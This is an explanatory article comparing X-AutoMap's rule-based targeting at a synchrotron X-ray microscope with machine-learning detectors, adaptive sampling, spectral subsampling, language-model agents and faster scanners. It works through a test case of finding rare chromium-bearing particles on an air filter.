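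Single-particle mass spectrometry analyses particles directly from the air instead of collecting them on a filter. A laser pulse breaks each particle into charged fragments, which the instrument sorts by mass. It can handle several particles a second, so a field campaign may collect hundreds of thousands of spectra. The spectra show metals, soot, organic matter and salts such as nitrate. However, amounts are hard to calculate because the signal depends on how well the laser vaporises each substance. The laser also breaks up the particle, so nobody can examine it again.

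| Method | Particles | Elements | Chemical form | Arrangement inside the particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-AutoMap | Reportedly up to 500 in ten hours | About silicon to arsenic at 12 keV, including traces | No | Yes, in 50-nanometre steps |
| Automated electron microscopy | Thousands in a session | Carbon and heavier, above about 0.1% | Only indirectly | Usually one spectrum per particle |
| Soft X-ray spectromicroscopy | Tens of regions in several days | Carbon, oxygen, iron and some others | Yes | Yes, down to about 30 nanometres |
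| Single-particle mass spectrometry | Hundreds of thousands in a campaign | Most, with uneven sensitivity | Partly, from fragments | No |

Automated electron microscopy or mass spectrometry would be better than X-AutoMap for measuring how common iron-calcium particles are in a city's air. X-AutoMap is better suited to locating a trace metal such as chromium inside a particle, and it does not destroy the particle, so researchers can measure its chemical form later.

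## Fixed rules compared with learned models, AI agents and faster instruments

X-AutoMap saves time by choosing targets with rules that a person wrote. Other groups leave the choice to a trained model or an AI agent, and some speed up the measurement so that nobody has to choose. They have tested these methods on very different samples, including thin films, iron oxide powders and computer chips.

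The methods are easier to compare on the same invented task, finding rare metal-bearing particles on a crowded filter. A patch of 200 by 200 micrometres holds 5,000 round particles, each one micrometre across, and ten of them contain chromium. The particles cover about a tenth of the patch, but with X-AutoMap's margins, the boxes around them would add up to half of it. Scanning every particle would therefore take at least half as long as scanning the whole patch.

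### Automation, autonomy and machine learning

Automation means that a machine carries out steps a person fixed in advance. An example is a queue that runs uniform fine scans of 64 tiles overnight, because nothing found in one tile affects how the next is scanned. Autonomy means that a system uses its own measurements to choose its next action, without an operator. With machine learning, a program derives the criteria for a choice from example data, so nobody has to write them down.

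A system can be autonomous without learning anything. A thermostat, for example, acts on its own measurements to maintain a temperature that someone else set. A network trained to sort old microscope images has learned from data, but it doesn't control the microscope.

X-AutoMap is autonomous in the narrow sense that it chooses where to scan from live data. It can't change its own rule or decide that another element deserves attention. The version in the preprint uses no machine learning. Readers of the press coverage could easily miss this, because AZoNano quotes Pattammattel on putting expert knowledge into "a computer model", which many will take to mean a trained one.

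### Why the team wrote rules, and what it plans next

Deleon and colleagues say they use rules mainly because rules need no training data and people can inspect them. Not needing training data matters at a shared facility, where few visiting groups would want to use a day of their beamtime to collect examples.

A rule that selects points by their chromium signal would work well on the test filter, provided that someone had thought to look for chromium and the signals were strong enough to pass the threshold. The coarse scan takes 13 minutes, ten fine scans of 2-micrometre squares take less than three minutes, and a minute of overhead per tile adds about an hour. Noise could add more time than any of these. If empty points average one count and the threshold is five, chance alone puts about 590 points over the threshold across the patch. Unless a later filter removes them, fine scans of these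 points take nine seconds each and add an hour and a half in total. The whole search would still take less than three hours.

The team's planned extensions address some of these weaknesses. Deleon and colleagues want to add machine learning that finds spatial, spectral and statistical patterns in large datasets, handles noise better and adjusts thresholds during a run. They also plan to use Bayesian models, which update a probability as evidence arrives, to guide sampling from tile to tile. One aim is to raise the chance of detecting rare particles.

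They don't specify a model, but a very simple one would estimate the chance that the next scan of a given particle type will be useful as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of scans of that type so far and s is the number that were useful. After 20 scans of windblown soil with nothing useful, the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5%. A type with one useful scan out of two has an estimate of 50%, so the program would turn to that type first.

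Such a model can also rule out particles too early. If one particle in 500 contains chromium and the program can't distinguish it from its neighbours on the coarse map, 20 scans have a 96% chance of finding none. The program would then lower its rating of the whole group, including the particles the scientist wanted. To avoid this, it would need to keep scanning some low-rated particles, much as a novelty search visits neglected areas.

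### Learned detectors

A learned detector gives each candidate a score instead of testing it against a written condition. In a very simple version,

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = b + w₁ × iron + w₂ × calcium + w₃ × silicon

where the element names stand for photon counts. Training means adjusting b and the weights w until the scores match labels that people have given to example particles. Suppose it settles on b = −3 and weights of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A particle with 8 iron counts, 6 calcium counts and 1 silicon count then scores 0.95. With 4 silicon counts it scores 0.5.

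X-AutoMap would have to accept or reject that particle, depending on whether the silicon produced a box. The detector can instead rank it halfway down a list, which the microscope can work through until time runs out. Practical detectors are usually neural networks with far more weights that can respond to shape and texture as well as brightness.

Training data for rare particles takes a lot of work to collect. With one chromium particle in every 500, getting 100 labelled examples would mean examining about 50,000 particles, ten times as many as in the test patch. But once trained, a detector can make quite a few mistakes without doing much harm. If it found 95% of the chromium particles in the test patch and wrongly picked 1% of the others, it would select nine or ten real targets and about 50 false ones. Scanning all of them would take 16 minutes.

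Brookhaven has since tried a more ambitious form of automatic selection on the microscope that X-AutoMap uses. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026) describes an experiment led by Hanfei Yan, the beamline's lead scientist, in which software analysed images as they arrived, identified regions of interest in a complex sample and directed the microscope to scan them in more detail, with no person involved.

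Speaking about complex features, Daniel Allan, who leads data engineering at the facility, said that "conventional methods cannot perform this task effectively and reliably". X-AutoMap is built on conventional methods, but it looks for bright spots whose elements fit a rule, so his remark doesn't necessarily count against it. The published account doesn't show how much better the newer approach is, because it gives no count of regions found or missed.

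### Adaptive sampling

X-AutoMap measures every point of a coarse grid before choosing where to measure next, whereas adaptive sampling starts with a few scattered points and repeatedly adds points where a model predicts the largest gain in information.

Argonne National Laboratory's Fast Autonomous Scanning Toolkit (FAST), published in 2023, is an early example. For each unmeasured point, a neural network estimates how much a measurement there would improve the reconstructed image. If two measured points both have a value of 10, a point between them is probably also about 10, so measuring it would add little. A measurement is more useful between points with values of 10 and 50, where the value is harder to predict. The software plans a short route through the points with the highest estimates, the microscope measures them, and the network uses the results to update its estimates.

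Argonne National Laboratory's *Autonomous X-ray Characterization* reports a live test on a thin film of tungsten diselenide. FAST reproduced the film's fine features with less than 25% of the usual number of points, and its calculations added less than 2% to the experiment's duration. According to Argonne, it found every bubble trapped under the film. FAST also needs very little training, and Argonne says in a release on the work that a generic image is enough.

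FAST suits a mostly smooth film better than a crowded filter. If it chose points by total signal on the test patch, it would mostly measure the edges of the 4,990 particles without chromium. Measuring a quarter of the patch's 16 million points at 10 milliseconds each would take 11 hours, slightly longer than X-AutoMap's reported run.

The model could follow the chromium map instead, which is blank almost everywhere. But unless a starting point landed on a chromium particle, the model would have no data to direct the scan there. With 1% of the points chosen at random to start, the scan would miss about 4% of particles a micrometre wide and 82% of particles a quarter of that width.

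### Fewer measurements of chemical form

The Argonne group has since applied the same idea to photon energies instead of positions, in X-ray absorption near-edge structure (XANES) spectroscopy, which identifies an element's chemical form from its absorption edge. Argonne physicist Shelly Kelly says in *Faster, smarter X‑ray spectroscopy with AI* that scientists previously had to make dozens or even hundreds of choices about where and how long to measure.

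The new method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a predicted absorption and an uncertainty at every energy. A second formula then ranks the energies. In simplified form, it could be

priority = uncertainty × weight

with a higher weight near the edge, where the shape of the spectrum carries most of the chemical information. An energy far above the edge with an uncertainty of 0.02 and a weight of 1 gets 0.02. One on the edge with half the uncertainty and a weight of 4 gets 0.04, so the beamline measures there next. The algorithm also compares the growing spectrum with known reference states, such as a charged and a discharged battery, and signals when it has enough data, according to Lab Manager.

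Argonne National Laboratory reports that, in tests on battery and catalyst materials, measuring at 15–20% of the usual energies produced good spectra, with peak positions accurate to within 0.1 electronvolts. The laboratory describes this as up to 80% fewer measurements in its announcement, which Nanowerk published on 2 March as *AI makes X-ray spectroscopy five times faster* (2026). The headline's "five times faster" holds only if the time falls in proportion to the number of measurements.

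At Diamond Light Source, the UK's synchrotron, researchers have gone further by skipping some positions as well as some energies. This works because a sample usually contains only a few compounds, so most measurements repeat information from others. For example, if a sample contains one compound in varying thickness, and one pixel's absorption is 2 at a low energy and 6 at a higher one, then a pixel with an absorption of 5 at the low energy must have 15 at the higher one. Researchers can calculate that value instead of measuring it.

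Meier, Lazzarino and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing acquisition time and radiation damage*, extend this to several compounds. They arrange the data as a matrix D, with a row for each energy and a column for each pixel, and use

D ≈ C U⁻¹ R

where R holds a few complete rows (full maps at selected energies), C holds a few complete columns (full spectra at selected pixels), and U holds the values where they cross. For two compounds and no noise, two maps and two spectra would be enough. One of the test datasets has 101 by 101 pixels and 149 energies, or 1.5 million measurements. Two maps and two spectra come to about 20,700, or 1.4%.

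The real figure is higher because the data are noisy and the microscope scans whole lines, not single pixels. The method starts with full maps at a few energies, chosen with the help of reference spectra if the scientist has them. It uses those maps to find the lines with the most variation and measures only those lines at the other energies. For the same dataset, three full maps and three lines at each remaining energy make up 4.9% of the measurements.

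Meier and colleagues tested this on eight complete scans of mixed iron oxide powders, hematite and magnetite. They gave the algorithm part of each scan and compared its reconstruction with the whole. Reconstructions from about 5% of the data were generally good, while those from the same amount of data on randomly chosen lines usually failed. On one dataset, 4% of the measurements were enough to recover 90% of the information.

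Neither method would find the chromium particles, since both begin with a sample the scientist already wants to study. But they could make it practical to study the particles X-AutoMap finds. Mapping iron's chemical form in 500 small regions would take 340 hours of counting. That would fall to 68 hours with 80% fewer energies and to 17 hours at Diamond's 5%, plus the time to change energies.

This approach would be weakest at detecting a rare compound. Three lines chosen at random from 101 have only a 27% chance of crossing a particle ten lines tall. The weighting improves those odds if the particle stands out in one of the full maps. If no line crosses it, the reconstruction can only represent it as a mixture of the other compounds, so an unusual particle may look ordinary.

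### AI agents

Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EAA*, define an agent as an autonomous system that collects information about its surroundings and acts on it to reach a goal. X-AutoMap would fit that definition, but the word now usually means a large language model that can operate tools, such as a program that moves a motor or starts a scan.

Argonne described a trial of such an agent on 5 October 2026. Researchers asked it in plain language to find the boundary between two regions of a computer chip. The Russian-language news report *ИИ впервые сел за пульт рентгеновского микроскопа* (Antipov, 2026) gives the steps. The team started the agent deep inside one region, so that nobody could give it the coordinates in advance. It scanned a small area, analyzed the image, chose a direction and moved. When it reached the boundary, it switched to a finer scan on its own.

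The images came from ptychography, in which a computer reconstructs a picture from how X-rays scatter at many overlapping spots. Reconstruction normally takes hours or days, which is too slow to steer an experiment. A model called PtychoFM reconstructed the images almost as fast as the microscope collected the data, so the agent had each result within seconds. Meta's Segment Anything Model 3 then separated the features in each image.

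The agent could take only low-risk actions alone and had to ask a person when the risk or its uncertainty was higher. MoveTheNeedle.news points out that Argonne's account includes no comparison with an experienced operator and no success rate across different chips.

A boundary is a long line, so a search that keeps moving in the right direction will eventually meet it. Isolated particles don't show an agent which way to search. If the agent looked at the test patch in frames 5 micrometres wide, there would be 1,600 frames. If the ten chromium particles were in ten different frames, the agent would need to look at about 145 on average to find the first. A coarse scan of the whole patch is a better start, and an agent could then work from the resulting maps.

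An agent is more useful when the target is easy to describe but hard to define with a fixed rule. Du and colleagues give the example of "a hexagon-shaped nanoparticle", and a pollution scientist might ask for fragments that look like brake debris. Du and colleagues argue that many beamline tasks are hard to reduce to fixed rules because they depend on what an image means. But they warn that language models can invent facts, choose the wrong tool or give a tool the wrong settings.

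Experiment Automation Agents lets scientists decide how much of an experiment to hand over to an AI model. At one extreme, ordinary code runs the experiment and uses the model to answer narrow questions, such as whether two images show the same feature. At the other, the model chooses every step until it marks the task as finished or sends a request for help.

Focusing the microscope uses both an AI agent and conventional code. The agent scans a line across a thin feature, and the code fits a bell curve to the result. A narrower curve means a sharper focus. The agent then adjusts the lens and takes a new image to check whether the sample has drifted. If the new image overlaps the last one, conventional code calculates the shift; otherwise, a separate agent searches for the lost feature.

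X-AutoMap could use a language model in the same limited way. The rules would handle the clear cases, and the program would send the model only the doubtful regions for a yes-or-no answer. At five seconds per answer, 500 doubtful regions would take 42 minutes. This might detect some of the particles that an uneven silicon background now hides, though the answers would need checking against fine scans.

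Waiting for human approval can take much longer than waiting for a model. Scripps AI Enablement's *CALMS* describes another Argonne system, which plans multi-step work at the laboratory's Hard X-ray Nanoprobe but requests human approval before carrying it out. A request made at night could therefore leave the microscope idle until morning. Northeastern University (2026) reports on an "AI X-ray scientist" that aligns samples, runs experiments and adjusts them when needed, and could take over work that X-AutoMap leaves to staff.

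### SYNAPS-I

The chip trial and Yan's experiment are part of SYNAPS-I, short for Synergistic Neutron and Photon Science – Intelligence. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads the project, with Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC as partners. The five labs want to share models and software across X-ray and neutron facilities instead of building a separate system for each instrument.

It is built around a foundation model, a large model that researchers train once on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The model has about a billion adjustable parameters and, according to Lab Manager, includes the physics of this kind of imaging. The team began with ptychography. Alec Sandy of Argonne told ASNT, a society for nondestructive testing, that the use of ptychography is growing rapidly as synchrotrons upgrade.

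Ptychography mainly shows structure, so it wouldn't pick out chromium on the test filter. Researchers would have to use the model alongside fluorescence maps or adapt it to them. The model also needs far more computing than X-AutoMap. Argonne has expanded the shared service behind the chip trial to 2,688 Nvidia chips, while an ordinary computer can search 50-by-50-pixel maps for blobs.

### Faster scanning and full-field detectors

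A fast enough microscope wouldn't need to choose targets. The Department of Energy's example, which makes a 3D image in about an hour, is also at NSLS-II and records 1,250 points a second, about 20 times the rate of the facility's current microscopes. Its makers tested it on a microelectronics sample and resolved details of roughly 6 nanometres in two dimensions and under 20 nanometres in three. With a faster detector and a stronger beam, it could record 10,000 points a second or more.

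At 1,250 points a second, a uniform fine scan of the test patch would take 3.6 hours, about a third of X-AutoMap's reported time. Each point would get 0.8 milliseconds instead of 10, so with the same beam the relative noise would be 3.5 times higher. That would be too noisy for a detailed map of a particle's interior, but noise matters less for finding particles. A particle a micrometre wide covers about 314 points, which together would collect 16 times as many photons from it as X-AutoMap's coarse scan does. The scan would also miss no particles between scan lines, and a scientist could search the finished map for any element the beam excites. Fine scans of the ten chromium particles at the slower setting would then take a few minutes.

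This looks like the strongest alternative to X-AutoMap for the test task, but that assessment is based on a rate achieved on chips. The Department of Energy gives no results for fluorescence from particles.

A full-field detector removes the need to scan. Its pixels record different parts of the sample at once, like a camera's, but each also measures the energy of the photons it receives. In *Evaluation of a Full Field Fluorescence Imager with Synchrotron Radiation* (2025), Maj, Deptuch and colleagues tested a prototype at NSLS-II with 32 by 32 pixels, each 100 micrometres wide. They used X-rays from thin foils of calcium, manganese, copper, lead and zirconium. Calcium's main peak was 138 electronvolts wide in the detector's measurements, narrow enough to separate calcium from iron but not from potassium's secondary peak.

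To show details of 50 nanometres, the detector would need optics that magnify the fluorescence 2,000 times. The prototype would then cover a square 1.6 micrometres wide, and the test patch would need more than 15,000 exposures. The planned full-scale version, with 256 by 256 pixels, would need about 250 exposures. Spreading the beam over the whole square also leaves less light for each point, so a full-field image isn't necessarily faster than a scan that collects the same number of photons.

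At 500-nanometre resolution, the larger detector could cover the patch in four exposures, but these would replace only X-AutoMap's coarse scan, which is already quick. Maj and colleagues have other uses in mind, such as watching elements move between soil and plant roots, which happens too fast for a scan to follow.

### Training, transparency and unfamiliar particles

| Approach | Needs beforehand | How a user can check its choices | Unfamiliar particles | Added delay |
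|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-AutoMap's rules | Elements, thresholds and a rule | Read the rule and rerun it on saved maps | Skips them unless they fit the rule | Usually under a minute per tile |
| Learned detector | Labelled examples | Test it on known particles | Hard to predict | Usually short after training |
| Adaptive sampling (FAST) | A generic training image | Inspect the predicted gains | Measures them if early points reveal a change | Under 2% of the experiment |
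| Subsampling at Diamond | Reference spectra, if available | Compare with a complete scan | May blend them into known compounds | Short calculations and energy changes |
| AI-guided spectroscopy | Knowledge of the edge and reference states | Inspect the uncertainty at each energy | May stop too early if no reference fits | Not reported |
| AI agent | Large trained models and control tools | Read its record of actions | An open question | Seconds, or hours if a person must approve |
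| Faster uniform scan | Nothing | No choices to check | Records them all | None, but more data to process |

An agent can also explain its choices in words, but these explanations don't prove how the model made them. Unlike a fixed rule, the model may make a different choice when given the same request again.

Almost every method for choosing particles has difficulty with unfamiliar ones. *Adapting General-Purpose Foundation Models for X-ray Ptychography in Low-Data Regimes* (2025) calls the performance of AI agents on new kinds of structures and image faults a critical open question, and introduces a set of expert-labelled tests to measure it. A general model has been trained on a wide range of images, so it might detect an odd particle that no rule covers, but it might also mistake an image fault for a discovery. For now, a cautious user could keep X-AutoMap's rules and set aside some beamtime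 for particles chosen by a model or at random.

### Why the speed-ups can't be ranked

The reported speedups are 4.4 times for X-AutoMap, about 4 for FAST, 5 for AI-guided spectroscopy, and about 20 for both the Diamond method and the new microscope. Tech Briefs' *Real-Time Nanoscale Imaging Could Accelerate Defense-Critical Materials Research* gives more than 100 for SYNAPS-I. These speedups are measured differently. X-AutoMap's is a ratio of hours, with a calculated baseline. Those for FAST, the spectroscopy and the Diamond method compare numbers of measurements and leave out some of the time between them. The microscope's compares its points per second with the rate of older instruments, which X-AutoMap's fine scans already exceeded.

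The figure for SYNAPS-I refers to the speed of analysis. If a scan takes ten hours and its analysis takes one, making the analysis 100 times faster shortens the total from 11 hours to just over ten. The same improvement would help much more in an experiment that has to wait for each image to be analyzed before it can continue.

The methods also differ in what they aim to record. FAST tries to reproduce the whole image and the Diamond method the whole set of spectra, while X-AutoMap deliberately leaves most of the sample without a fine scan. However fast it is, X-AutoMap's result is useless to someone who wants a complete map. Someone who wants ten chromium particles has little use for a perfect image of the other 4,990, and would compare the methods by how many chromium particles each finds per hour, at the same level of detail and on the same filter.
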